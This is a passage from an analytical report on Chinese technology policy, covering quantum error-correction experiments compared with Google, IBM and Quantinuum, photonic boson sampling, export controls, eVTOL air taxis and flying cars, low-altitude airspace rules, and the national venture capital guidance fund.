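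The absolute error rates differ even more. Willow's logical qubit failed in 0.14% of rounds at distance 7. Lin and colleagues measured an average of about 1.55% at distance 3 on Zuchongzhi. Reducing that by a factor of 1.40 at each of the two steps to distance 7 would give roughly 0.8%, more than five times Willow's rate.

Chinese accounts also make the race look closer than it was. Wang Min's *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑* (2026) dates both distance-7 results to 2025, when the journals printed them. But Google had posted its paper online in August 2024, 16 months before the Chinese paper appeared.

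### Logical gates at distance 3

A computer also has to change the information it stores, which a quantum computer does with gates. Zuchongzhi's 107 qubits are too few to hold two logical qubits at distance 7, so the team went back to distance 3 to test gates.

The qubits on a flat chip can interact only with their neighbors, which rules out most direct ways of linking two logical qubits. The team used lattice surgery, which joins two grids by switching on comparisons across the gap between them. The combined result shows whether the two logical qubits agree without revealing the value of either, and this links them. Switching those comparisons off splits the grids again. Engineers can also grow a grid, shrink it or turn it 90 degrees while the code keeps protecting the information inside.

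The researchers built three logical gates from these moves. A controlled-NOT (CNOT) gate uses three regions of the chip (for the control, the target and a helper), 65 physical qubits and six rounds of error checking.

| Logical gate | What it does | Mean fidelity | Fidelity of a random result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNOT | Flips one qubit if another is 1 | 0.643 | 0.25 |
| Hadamard (H) | Turns a 0 or 1 into an equal combination, and back | 0.854 | 0.5 |
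| Phase (S) | Shifts the phase by a quarter turn | 0.846 | 0.5 |

Fidelity measures how close the result is to the intended one, with 1 as perfect. The CNOT's fidelity is about halfway between that of a random result and a perfect one. If its errors are random, two CNOTs in a row would have a fidelity of about 0.46, and a circuit of ten would produce mostly noise. An unprotected CNOT on two physical qubits would be far more accurate, since the basic two-qubit gate fails only about once in 200 tries. Some of the lost fidelity comes from errors in preparing and reading out the logical qubits, which Lin and colleagues couldn't fully separate from errors in the gates.

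So the protection does more harm than good at this size. The experiment still matters because it shows that one chip can carry out a complete set of these gates with the same few moves. Other groups had demonstrated some of the moves individually. The team also used every run, whereas many groups improve their figures by discarding runs in which they detect a problem (post-selection).

In *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University linked two distance-3 logical qubits on a 125-qubit system. The fidelity they found for the linked pair depended on which runs they kept. It was at least 0.53 after they discarded runs with leakage, which left 17.6% of the data, and at least 0.925 when they kept only the runs with no detected error, about 0.5% of them. Discarding runs in this way, called post-selection,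 is useful for studying a device, but a long calculation would almost never finish without a detected error. USTC's linked pairs had fidelities of 0.55 to 0.62 without discarding any runs.

### What Zuchongzhi still lacks

**Lower physical error rates** would help most. Lin and colleagues' simulations suggest that if these rates were halved, the three gates would improve markedly as the code distance grew. For two-qubit gates, that means an error rate of about 0.25%, slightly lower than the 0.33% Google reported for Willow in 2024, so the goal is demanding but not remote.

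Under this rule, halving the physical error rates would save roughly nine-tenths of the hardware needed for a logical qubit that fails only once in 100 million rounds. With an error rate of 0.8% at distance 7 and an improvement of 1.40 per step, the team would need a distance of about 89, or nearly 16,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Halving the physical errors would double the improvement per step to 2.8 and cut the distance-7 error rate to one-sixteenth. A distance of 29, or about 1,700 physical qubits, would then be enough. The formula is only approximate over such a range.

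Larger codes need larger chips, and some components on a large chip always perform poorly. On a 120-qubit IBM chip, a distance-5 logical qubit failed in 1.9% of rounds, and in 0.9% after researchers rearranged the checks to avoid the worst qubits (Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues, 2026, *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*). Even then, it did no better than the best distance-3 grids on the same chip. On an older 156-qubit IBM design with fewer connections, a code that filled the whole device failed in about 3 to 4% of rounds (McLauchlan, Nixon and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor*). USTC will face the same problem when it makes a chip several times the size of Zuchongzhi 3.2.

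**Magic states** would make the machine universal. The CNOT, H and S gates generate the Clifford gates, and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these, so even a perfect version of the December experiment would have no advantage over a laptop. A universal machine needs at least one other gate, usually the T gate, which shifts the phase by an eighth of a turn. The surface code has no simple protected way to perform the T gate, so engineers prepare a separate logical qubit in a "magic" state and use it up to carry out the gate.

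Magic states are always too inaccurate when first made. Distillation turns many poor magic states into a few good ones. A newer method, cultivation, starts with a small magic state, checks it repeatedly, discards it if a check suggests an error, and enlarges those that pass. Producing good magic states had risked taking up to 95% of a quantum computer's resources, according to EconoTimes' *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow* (2026). The USTC team reported in 2023 that it had made magic states good enough to distill, but it has not yet combined them with the new gates.

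Fast decoding becomes essential once a calculation uses T gates, because each step depends on the corrected result of the last one, so the decoder has to finish while the calculation is running. When a calculation uses only Clifford gates, researchers can store the measurements and work out the corrections afterwards.

### How China compares with the leaders

Google has the best superconducting memory and the best magic states. In October 2026, Rosenfeld and Gidney announced in *Bringing the magic* that cultivation works on its Willow chip. The experiment used 54 of the chip's qubits, cut errors about 40-fold and produced magic states with 99.99% fidelity (Rojas, 2026, *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*).

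IBM and the University of Chicago have run the largest encoded calculation, using 70 logical qubits, 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on a sampling task beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that encoding cut the error rates to about a tenth of the physical ones. IBM must have used a code that needs far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit than USTC's, probably one that detects errors better than it corrects them. Seventy logical qubits like USTC's would take 1,190 physical qubits even at distance 3, more than any chip IBM is known to have built.

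Quantinuum, an American-British company, is far ahead on accuracy. Its 98-qubit Helios machine stores qubits in ions, charged atoms that electric fields hold in place. Helios made about five errors per million rounds, some 1,500 times fewer than the estimate for Zuchongzhi (EconoTimes, 2026, *Quantinuum Records Three Failures in 580,000 Quantum Memory Checks*). Its code differs from the surface code, but distance means the same thing in both, and each step up in distance cut errors about 12-fold (Ivezic, 2026, *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*). A logical two-qubit gate at distance 5 failed about 7 times in 100,000 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Quantinuum Measures Two-Qubit Gate Errors at Distance 5 on Helios*).

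Harvard University's team uses neutral atoms, which lasers hold and move. *Experimental Quantum Error Correction Below Threshold* describes how the team combined below-threshold error correction, logical gates, a route to universal computation and the reuse of qubits on one 448-atom platform.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Logical memory, errors per round | Gain per step in distance | Linking two logical qubits | Universal computation |
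|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 (USTC) | 107, superconducting | about 0.8% at *d* = 7 (estimate) | 1.4 | CNOT, 64% | Not yet |
| Zhejiang University | 125, superconducting | 2.8–3.7% at *d* = 3* | – | Linked pair, at least 53%* | Simple magic states* |
| Willow (Google) | 105, superconducting | 0.14% at *d* = 7 | 2.1 | – | Magic states, 99.99% |
| Nighthawk (IBM) | 120, superconducting | 0.9% at *d* = 5 | about 1 | Linked pair, over 93%* | – |
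| Helios (Quantinuum) | 98, ions | 0.0005% at *d* = 7 | about 12 | Gate, 99.993% at *d* = 5 | Small demonstration |
| Harvard | 448, neutral atoms | – | 2.1 | Several logical gates | Main parts shown together |

*After discarding some runs.

The figures for linking two qubits are the hardest to compare, because IBM's linked pairs test one result, while USTC's CNOT score averages over all possible inputs. IBM's team also discarded the 60% of runs in which the logical qubits had started badly. But its linked pairs scored so far above USTC's 55 to 62% that discarding those runs probably doesn't explain the whole gap. IBM's distance-3 memory is also better.

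The main weakness of ions is speed. A round of error correction takes about a microsecond on a chip like Willow and at least a thousand times longer with ions. Gidney's estimate of a week for breaking an RSA key assumes the faster rate, and the same design would take about 20 years at a thousandth of the speed. Superconducting groups, including USTC, could therefore still overtake Quantinuum if they reduce their errors. Helios also has no room for a second logical qubit as large as the one in its largest memory test, which used 73 qubits (EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Reports Lower Helios Memory Errors, Higher Qubit Use*, 2026).

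China is therefore among the leaders but not in first place. Its best claim to a first is demonstrating the full set of Clifford gates on the surface code without discarding any runs. USTC is behind Google in superconducting memory, and no Chinese group has matched the ion or neutral-atom results in the table.

Whether China can meet the plan's goal by 2030 depends on how large the computer has to be. On 2 December 2026 Quantinuum announced a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios with live decoding, though it decoded the hardest test only after the run, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026). USTC could plausibly do something similar within four years, and officials could then call the goal met. A machine that does useful work is much less likely by then. Quantinuum and IBM both start from better hardware than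 China's, and Quantinuum is aiming for fault tolerance by 2029, while IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits for the same year.

### A photonic machine that does one thing

China is in a stronger position on specialized quantum computers. In June 2026 the state-owned operator China Telecom put a photonic quantum computer, Tianyan-P2000, online for outside users. It shares its core design with Jiuzhang 4.0, a USTC prototype described in *Nature* that May (China Daily's *Breakthrough unveiled in quantum computing*, 2026).

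The machine performs Gaussian boson sampling. Lasers produce pulses of a special kind of light, the pulses interfere in a network of optical parts, and detectors count the photons leaving each exit. The pattern of counts varies between runs, and some patterns are more likely than others. As the number of photons grows, calculating these probabilities becomes impractical for an ordinary computer, but the optical machine produces a sample each time it runs.

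China Telecom says the system can control 2,682 photons and took 29 microseconds to finish a benchmark task that would take a classical supercomputer 16 billion years. Such comparisons are based on the best classical method known at the time. In 2024 Changhun Oh and colleagues found a much faster way to simulate earlier experiments, including USTC's, by exploiting the photons those machines lost. The builders of Jiuzhang 4.0 reduced the losses partly to counter this method, so the new claim is stronger, but someone may still find another faster classical method.

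A bigger doubt is whether anyone needs the samples. China Telecom offers applications in graph analysis, drug discovery, spectral computation and machine vision. Graph analysis is the easiest to explain. A user can encode a network in the machine's settings, and the samples then tend to pick out groups of closely linked points, which can help match a drug molecule to a protein. Ordinary computers are also good at this, and China Telecom has not shown that its machine beats them at a job a customer would pay for. The platform's 4 million completed tasks don't show that customers need this machine's samples, because the total covers all the quantum computers the platform hosts.

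USTC's first machine of this kind detected up to 76 photons in 2020, so the design has scaled. If the plan's "scalable specialized" computer only has to be large and hard for a classical computer to simulate, China arguably has one already. A boson-sampling machine can't run Shor's algorithm, so it isn't a step toward breaking codes.

### Codes, secure links and self-reliance

Codebreaking is the obvious reason for a government to want a universal quantum computer. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA encryption would take roughly 9,000 times as many qubits as Zuchongzhi 3.2 has, and the qubits would also have to be better. But an intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists, so secrets that must be kept for decades are already at risk. Governments are responding with post-quantum cryptography, new encryption that runs on ordinary computers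 and should resist quantum attack. The United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and China began collecting proposals for its own in 2025.

Chinese officials also have defensive reasons. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, they had good cause to want communications that the United States couldn't tap. The plan's quantum network between satellites and the ground serves this purpose. It sends encryption keys as single photons, and anyone who intercepts the photons disturbs them in a way the two users can detect. China launched the first satellite for such experiments, Micius, in 2016 and opened a 2,000-kilometer fiber line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017.

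No other country has a comparable network, but its value is disputed. The US National Security Agency advises against using quantum key distribution for sensitive government systems. The equipment is costly, and users have to trust the relay stations on long lines and still need another method to confirm whom they are talking to. Post-quantum software avoids most of these problems. The network doesn't depend on a quantum computer, so China could succeed at one and fail at the other.

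Self-reliance may be the strongest motive. If quantum computers prove important for chemistry, materials or defense, the United States would probably restrict access to them, as it has with advanced chips. A government that expects this has reason to fund its own machine long before anyone knows what it will be worth.

### Why nobody knows what China spends

The most quoted figure for Chinese public spending on quantum technology is about $15 billion, from the consultancy McKinsey. It is a total of announced funding, with no clear time period. Over five years it would average $3 billion a year, three times what the US federal government spends on quantum research, but over fifteen years the annual amount would be about the same as the US figure.

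Announcements are also an unreliable measure of how much money laboratories receive. In 2017 newspapers reported that a national quantum laboratory in Hefei would cost 76 billion yuan (more than $11 billion), and many later estimates seem to be based largely on that one number. Other writers count a state-backed venture fund as quantum funding, although it also invests in AI, hydrogen and many other fields.

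Adding up actual grants is no easier. For the *Science* experiment, Lin and colleagues acknowledge funding from a central government program for quantum technology, the national science foundation, Anhui province, the city of Shanghai, and the science bureau and high-tech zone of Jinan. Counting only central budgets would miss the local money, but adding up every program's announced total might count some money twice, because local governments often match central grants. Either total would also be incomplete because military spending is secret.

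Even an accurate figure for public spending would exaggerate China's advantage, because American companies and their investors pay for much of the work at Google, IBM and Quantinuum. Chinese firms have been pulling back from quantum research. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023 and donated the equipment to Zhejiang University, and Baidu gave its laboratory to a state-backed institute soon afterwards.

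### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales to China's main quantum groups in November 2021, when it put a Hefei laboratory and the equipment maker QuantumCTek on its trade blacklist. It added 22 more organizations in May 2024, including USTC as a whole. That September it began requiring licenses to export advanced quantum computers and some of the equipment used in them, such as powerful refrigerators and low-noise amplifiers. Several allied countries have similar rules.

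These controls haven't stopped Chinese groups from making chips of about the same size as Google's. A quantum chip is much easier to make than an advanced processor, because its features are large and a university clean room can produce it. The surrounding equipment is more vulnerable. Superconducting qubits need refrigerators that reach about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and the leading supplier, Bluefors, is Finnish. Chinese companies now make these refrigerators too. QuantumCTek has also joined the research, and around 30 of its employees co-wrote the *Science* paper.

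It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed USTC. Its two-qubit gates have about one and a half times the error rate of Willow's, which could be due to worse equipment, Google's larger budget or Google's longer experience with this kind of chip. The controls will probably matter more as the machines get larger. A laboratory can cool 107 qubits in one refrigerator that it bought years ago or built itself, but for 100,000 qubits it would need many large refrigerators, thousands of amplifiers and a great deal of cabling, all of consistently high quality. China's suppliers have yet to show that they can deliver that.

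## Flying cars and the low-altitude economy

The plan's passages on low-flying aircraft don't mention flying cars. The phrase comes from press coverage. *China unveils its plan to dominate the future of technology and AI* (Horn and Tse, 2026), published by Australia's ABC News, listed "low-altitude equipment" among the areas China would fund and explained it as flying cars and drone deliveries, describing both as already operating. Drone deliveries are, but by late 2026 nobody in China could buy an air taxi ticket or take delivery of a flying car from XPeng, the carmaker closest to selling one.

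### What the plan asks for

The entry on low-altitude equipment in Box 3 calls for heavy-lift fixed-wing drones and long-endurance vertical take-off aircraft. It also covers automated flight, electric and hybrid propulsion, traffic management, and low-cost defenses against drones. The inclusion of hybrids, which burn fuel to generate electricity in flight, suggests that the drafters don't expect batteries alone to be enough. The two passenger aircraft closest to the Chinese market run only on batteries and fly for less than half an hour, so they hardly meet the entry's call for long endurance.

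The plan classifies the low-altitude economy as an emerging industry rather than an industry of the future. That classification fits drones, which already have a large market, much better than passenger aircraft. The wording is also restrained. In EUCLERA's translation, the government wants to "accelerate" robotics and aerospace but promote the "sound and orderly development" of the low-altitude economy.

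### How an eVTOL flies

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. The simplest kind works like a camera drone but is large enough to carry people. Each motor turns a propeller, and a computer constantly adjusts the propellers' speeds. To climb, it speeds them all up. To move forward, it speeds up the rear propellers, which tilts the aircraft so that some of the thrust pushes it forward. Half the propellers spin clockwise and half counterclockwise, and the computer turns the aircraft by running one group faster than the other.

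This design needs no gearbox or tail rotor, and the computer does most of the flying. Its weakness is that the propellers have to hold up the whole weight all the time. The power needed to hover, before any losses, is

P = T × √(T / 2ρA)

where T is the thrust (equal to the weight), ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the propellers sweep. Helicopters need less power for their weight because a long rotor sweeps a large area.

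The EH216-S, a two-seater from the Guangzhou company EHang, weighs up to 620 kilograms, including 220 kilograms of passengers and luggage. It has eight pairs of propellers. If each pair sweeps a circle 1.6 meters across, the total area is about 16 square meters, and the formula gives about 75 kilowatts for hovering. Losses in the propellers and motors would raise that to perhaps 120 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatt-hours a minute. A battery pack that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram would need 10 kilograms for every minute of hovering.

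Flying forward takes perhaps a third less power than hovering because the propellers keep meeting fresh air. EHang gives the range as 30 kilometers, which is 18 minutes at 100 kilometers an hour. Replacing an 80-kilogram passenger with more battery would add about 20 kilometers but halve the number of passengers. Making the whole aircraft heavier doesn't help much either, since 10% more weight takes 15% more power.

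Gasoline holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram. Even after an engine loses three-quarters of that as heat, gasoline delivers 15 times as much energy per kilogram as the battery. This is why a four-seat Robinson R44 helicopter can fly about 550 kilometers. Better batteries would allow longer electric flights. In 2024 an EH216-S with an experimental battery of 480 watt-hours per kilogram flew for 48 minutes, about twice its usual time.

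Wings are the other way to extend range, because at speed a wing holds up an aircraft with much less power than propellers need. XPeng's six-seat A868 tilts its propellers forward after take-off and then flies like a plane. It has completed a test flight that included the switch to forward flight, according to Yicai's *何小鹏：全球首张有人驾驶eVTOL TC认证进入最后阶段* (2026).

### EHang's pilotless taxi

The EH216-S carries two passengers and no pilot. It follows a preset route while staff watch from the ground. China's civil aviation regulator, the CAAC, has issued all four of the main certificates for it:

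- a type certificate, which approves the design;
- a production certificate, which approves the factory;
- an airworthiness certificate, which covers each individual aircraft;
- an operating certificate, which lets a company run flights with it.

No other Chinese eVTOL maker has all four. EHang still needs a further approval before it can sell tickets to the public. National Business Daily's *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (2026) describes EHang's center in a Hefei park, where people can book a flight on their phones, but the service was still a trial in July. EHang has run trials there and in Guangzhou for about a year and a half. The flights are for sightseeing, so they don't yet replace any other form of transport.

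A piloted light sport plane unrelated to EHang had a serious accident in late June 2026. Regulators then became more cautious about the whole low-altitude industry, which slowed approvals, acceptance of deliveries and the start of commercial services, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明* (2026). EHang withdrew its full-year revenue forecast of 600 million yuan, after revenue of 104 million in the first half.

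The accident explains the delay in Hefei, but not the fall in EHang's deliveries, which had already begun. Caixin's *一季度低空飞行器销量骤减* (2026) reports that EHang sold only four EH216 aircraft in the first quarter, almost 64% fewer than a year earlier. It delivered 35 in the second quarter, down from 52 in the same quarter of 2025. Hu Huazhi, EHang's chief executive, says that neither demand nor technology is to blame. A company that can't charge passengers has little reason to buy a second aircraft at the list price of 2.39 million yuan.

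EHang held 930 million yuan in cash and investments at the end of June and was losing about 127 million a quarter. If it uses up cash as fast as it reports losses, the money will last less than two years. Meanwhile, it earns more from drone light shows, and in November it launched a firefighting version of the aircraft, the EH216-EK, for forests, warehouses and industrial sites (Eastmoney's *亿航智能发布EH216-EK大载重消防eVTOL航空器* (2026)). It also hopes to get a commercial operating certificate in Thailand before the end of 2026.

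The EH216-S has a good safety record, but it has made too few flights to show that it is as safe as an airliner. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, and EHang says all of them were safe. An aircraft that crashed on average once in 33,000 flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100,000 without a crash. Airlines have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. The EH216-S can keep flying if a motor fails, but it can't glide to the ground if it loses all power.

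### XPeng's car with an aircraft in the back

XPeng's flying-car affiliate, Aridge, is developing the Land Aircraft Carrier, a six-wheeled car that fits in a standard parking space and carries a two-seat aircraft folded inside. The driver stops somewhere open, unloads the aircraft and flies it with a single control stick. In *This Chinese Company Just Took A Big Step Towards Flying Cars*, Adorno (2026) describes watching a pilot fly the aircraft for about five minutes in Guangzhou on a visit XPeng arranged.

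The aircraft can fly for at most 20 minutes. The car can recharge it six times, taking about 30 minutes each time. An owner who started with a full battery and used all six recharges would get up to 140 minutes in the air and spend about three hours charging. XPeng designed the aircraft to reach 2,500 meters, but the legal limit in China is currently 120 meters.

XPeng presents the vehicle as a way to fly at scenic places. It is meant for leisure, like a boat towed on a trailer, and will not get commuters over traffic jams. Customers will need a pilot's qualification as well as an ordinary driving license, and Aridge is planning flying camps and training bases for them.

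Aridge has more than 7,000 orders for its flying car, expects to charge no more than 2 million yuan and plans to start deliveries in mid-2027, according to iFeng's *小鹏“陆地航母”订单破7000台* (2026). A customer can reserve one with a deposit of 10,000 yuan, about 0.5% of the maximum price. If most of the orders are such deposits, they are better evidence of curiosity than of demand.

The company had earlier aimed to deliver in 2026. Euronews' *Flying cars could launch in China in months, says Xpeng* (2026) fits the new date only if certification goes to plan. The CAAC took 33 months to approve EHang's design. By November it had been examining XPeng's for 32 months, and the carmaker's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said then that the process was in its final stage. Approval in early 2027 therefore seems plausible. The company would then need its production certificate to deliver in volume.

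| | EH216-S | Land Aircraft Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Who flies it | A computer, with staff on the ground | The owner, with a pilot's qualification |
| Price in China | 2.39 million yuan | No more than 2 million yuan expected, car included |
| Certificates held | Type, production, airworthiness, operating | None of these |
| Still needed | Approval to sell tickets | Type and production certificates, then airworthiness |
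| Delivered, first half of 2026 | 39 | None |
| Where it flies | Trial sites in Guangzhou and Hefei | Tests and demonstrations |
| Accidents | None, according to EHang | Two aircraft collided in September 2025 |

The collision happened during a rehearsal for an air show in Changchun. The two aircraft were flying too close together, and one caught fire as it landed. The company said everyone at the site was safe. An automatic system can keep two aircraft apart if each receives the other's position, but this would be much harder with thousands of owners flying for fun than in a rehearsed display.

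A prototype that first flew in Hunan in November 2026 comes closer to being a flying car than either of these. It has no wings, carries a pilot and can also drive on roads, according to CGTN's *It flies, it drives* (2026). A vehicle that both drives and flies has to lift its wheels, suspension and crash protection every time it takes off. The extra weight is a serious handicap when each minute of flight needs 10 kilograms of battery, and XPeng avoids it by leaving the car on the ground.

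### Airspace, landing sites and law

Air taxis also need access to airspace, most of which is controlled by the military in China. Pilots have traditionally needed permission for each flight. Since 2024, small drones have been able to fly below 120 meters in designated areas without requesting permission each time, but passenger aircraft have no such general exemption. The plan calls for more precise management of low-altitude airspace, which in practice means opening particular altitude layers and routes at particular times.

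Landing sites are easier to build but have to be close together. An EH216-S has a range of 30 kilometers, but with some energy held back for emergencies it can safely link places perhaps 20 kilometers apart. Each site needs chargers, fire equipment and a clear approach, and the neighbors have to accept the noise. In 2024, Shenzhen set a target of more than 1,000 low-altitude landing sites by the end of 2026, though a site for parcel drones may be little more than a cabinet on a roof.

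Air traffic controllers talk to pilots by radio, which won't work for thousands of drones. A low-altitude system has to track every aircraft automatically, check planned routes for conflicts and send out new routes when the weather changes or a rescue helicopter comes through. Radar often can't detect aircraft between tall buildings, so cities are adding sensors to mobile-phone masts. Cities' systems also need to work together, or they will lose track of aircraft flying from one city into the next.

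The plan also promises to strengthen airworthiness certification. The rules for small planes and helicopters don't fit an aircraft with 16 propellers and no pilot, so the regulator's engineers have to write special conditions for each new design and then check that the maker meets them. In July 2026 the CAAC published its first list of compliant makers of passenger eVTOLs and offered them support. Gasgoo's *China's CAAC names four eVTOL makers in first airworthiness compliance roster* (2026) names EHang, Aridge, Volant and AutoFlight. A maker can be on the list without having a certificate, as Aridge is.

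The law is further along. Parliament's standing committee passed a revised Civil Aviation Law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires the authorities to consider the low-altitude economy's needs when they divide up airspace. The plan, adopted between those two dates, still lists low-altitude legislation as work to do, presumably because the law leaves most of the detail to later regulations. The law took effect only days after the June accident, so operators gained a better legal basis just as officials became less willing to grant approvals.

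Flying car makers are also looking for friendlier regulators abroad. Aridge has agreed with Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, to set up a supervised trial zone there (Yicai Global's *Xpeng-Backed Flying Car Giant Aridge Partners With UAE* (2026)).

### Trillions of yuan, mostly without passengers

The CAAC forecast that China's low-altitude economy would reach 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 and 3.5 trillion in 2035, figures that many articles repeat. CCID Consulting, a firm under MIIT, estimated it at 506 billion yuan in 2023 and expected it to pass 1 trillion in 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if the two bodies count different things. Nearly 40% of CCID's total comes from indirect effects, such as business for suppliers and spending by customers, so the total is much larger than what companies earn from making and flying aircraft.

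In CCID's breakdown for 2023, civil drones were worth 117 billion yuan and eVTOLs, the passenger aircraft, just under 1 billion, or 0.2% of the total. CCID expected eVTOLs to reach 9.5 billion yuan in 2026. Reaching that figure would take about 45 companies earning revenue at EHang's pace in the first half of the year, and a good part of EHang's revenue now comes from drone shows.

Drone revenue comes from filming, surveying, inspecting power lines and spraying crops. The most futuristic uses are still small. Caixin reported in May 2026 that DJI, the world's largest drone maker, doesn't expect drone logistics or passenger eVTOLs to operate at scale in the short term. DJI sells drones for other purposes, so it loses little by saying this, but it also knows the costs better than most forecasters. The low-altitude economy could well reach 3.5 trillion yuan on the official count even if very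 few people commute by air.

### Spraying crops and delivering lunch

Crop spraying is the best evidence for a link between low-altitude aircraft and labor shortages. China had about 251,000 spraying drones in 2024, which treated about 178 million hectares, counting a field each time it was sprayed. If a person with a backpack sprayer covers a hectare a day, the same work would take about 700,000 people working full-time for a year.

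Although China as a whole has too many farmers, villages whose young people have left are short of workers when pests arrive and every field needs spraying in the same week. Spraying by hand also exposes people to pesticide. The work therefore meets both of the conditions in the plan's sentence on embodied AI, which are scarce labor and danger, although that sentence doesn't mention drones. Farmers adopted spraying drones years before this plan because they were cheaper and faster.

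Delivery is a weaker case. Millions of people deliver food, many because they can't find better work, although couriers appear on the government's lists of hard-to-fill jobs. Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, had made about 450,000 drone deliveries by the end of 2024, while its couriers carry tens of millions of orders a day. Someone has to load each drone, and the customer usually has to walk to a locker. Drones make the most sense where a courier would take a long time, such as across a bay or up a mountain.

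Air taxis don't relieve any labour shortage, because a pilotless one replaces a driver, and Chinese cities have so many ride-hailing drivers that several have warned newcomers to stay away. Until the regulations are settled, the industry will mostly need more people with scarce skills, including certification engineers, maintenance staff and, if XPeng delivers its 7,000 orders, flying instructors.

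## State funds, first buyers and trial rules for new industries

EHang has a certified air taxi but isn't allowed to sell tickets for it. Robot makers have plenty of investors but too few customers, and quantum laboratories have hardly any market. The government has tools for each of these problems, including investment funds, public purchasing and trial zones where the usual rules don't apply.

The best-known instrument is a national venture capital fund, whose size the press usually puts at 1 trillion yuan. The central government is contributing a tenth of that. One of the fund's three regional branches has 55 billion yuan to invest and had made final decisions on about 5.6 billion by the end of October 2026. Research on earlier Chinese industrial policy suggests that such support can help companies gain market share, but at a high cost and often without making them more productive.

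### Where the trillion yuan comes from

The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund on 26 December 2025. The ministry contributes 100 billion yuan, which it raises by selling very long-term government bonds, according to Jin (2026) in *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创*. An earlier national fund began in 2007 with 1 billion yuan, according to China Policy's *launching a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*.

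The money passes through three levels. A national company invests in regional funds for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. Local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors add their own money. The regional funds then put at least 80% of their investments into smaller sub-funds, which raise more money and buy shares in startups. The regional funds can invest the rest directly in companies.

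Officials hope that fundraising will bring the total to 1 trillion yuan. The headline of the International Federation of Robotics' *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) is misleading because, according to the article itself, the fund is expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and the private sector over 20 years.

Even the hoped-for total of 1 trillion yuan is hard to reproduce. Each of the three regional funds has over 50 billion yuan, according to National Business Daily's *一周产业基金* (2026), so together they have at least 150 billion. According to China Daily (2025), officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, with their average size capped at 1 billion yuan. Six hundred sub-funds at that limit would hold 600 billion, and direct investments might add 30 billion. To reach a trillion, the fund would need nearly 1,000 sub-funds,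 or officials would have to count money that other investors put into the same startups.

Much of the outside money will probably also come from the state. National Business Daily describes a new 1 billion yuan materials fund in Zhuzhou whose investors are a national fund for state companies, a provincial fund, an arm of the oil company CNPC, and the city's investment group. If the guidance fund's partners look like this, a ten-to-one ratio would reflect Beijing's ability to coordinate public money much more than private investors' confidence.

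### What the fund looks for, and what it has bought

The sub-funds must put at least 70% of their capital into seed- or early-stage companies. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global (2025), the fund favors companies valued at under 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan in each. These criteria rule out Unitree and AgiBot, and probably the better-known makers of brain implants.

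The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its shares. Many Chinese venture funds last seven to ten years, which is too short for some of these technologies. Neuracle, for example, was 15 years old when surgeons implanted the first NEO it had sold.

The Ministry of Finance will judge the fund on policy results and compliance with rules, not on the profit or loss of a single project or year, according to Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. Officials who lose state money can get into trouble, so managers of state funds have tended to buy into safe, mature companies, or to make founders promise to buy the shares back if the company fails to list on time. The new standard should make managers more willing to take risks, but it could also let a badly run fund go on for many years before anyone could prove it was badly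 run.

The fund has started slowly. Zhu reported 49 sub-funds and 27 projects at the launch, but Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) states that the agreements were preliminary. The figures below for the Yangtze delta come from Jin.

| Yangtze delta fund, end of October 2026 | Sub-funds | Direct projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted for detailed review | 66 | 12 | 18.5 billion yuan |
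| Final decision to invest | 19 | 7 | 5.6 billion yuan |

The Beijing-area fund had signed contracts with four sub-funds and one company by March, according to GMT8 Press's *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026). By early July it had preliminary agreements with nine more managers.

The published totals aren't broken down by technology, so it's unclear how much of this has reached makers of robots, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computers. Xinhua's list of fields in the first agreements includes quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces but not robots, although some robot companies may come under AI.

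The central government's contribution to the fund is small compared with what other investors are putting in. Spread over ten years, it comes to 10 billion yuan a year across all the fields the fund covers. By Gasgoo's count, investors put 93.5 billion yuan into Chinese embodied AI in the first half of 2026 alone. The fund could matter more in quantum computing, where Alibaba and Baidu have pulled out and a startup may wait decades for customers.

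### Sharing the losses

The plan promises to share financial risk. In November 2026 Ren Zhongbao, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation department, said this includes loan guarantees, compensation for losses and insurance designed for technology companies, according to Beijing News' *“十五五”期间如何培育壮大新动能，国家发展改革委划重点* (2026).

Loans show why a government might do this. Suppose a bank lends 10 million yuan to each of 20 startups for a year at 4% interest. If one fails and repays nothing, the other 19 pay 7.6 million in interest, and the bank loses 2.4 million before its own costs. If a city covers half of the lost loan, the bank makes 2.6 million before those costs. A venture investor can accept many failures because one success may return fifty times the investment, but a bank earns at most the interest. The danger is that a bank with half its losses covered will check borrowers less carefully.

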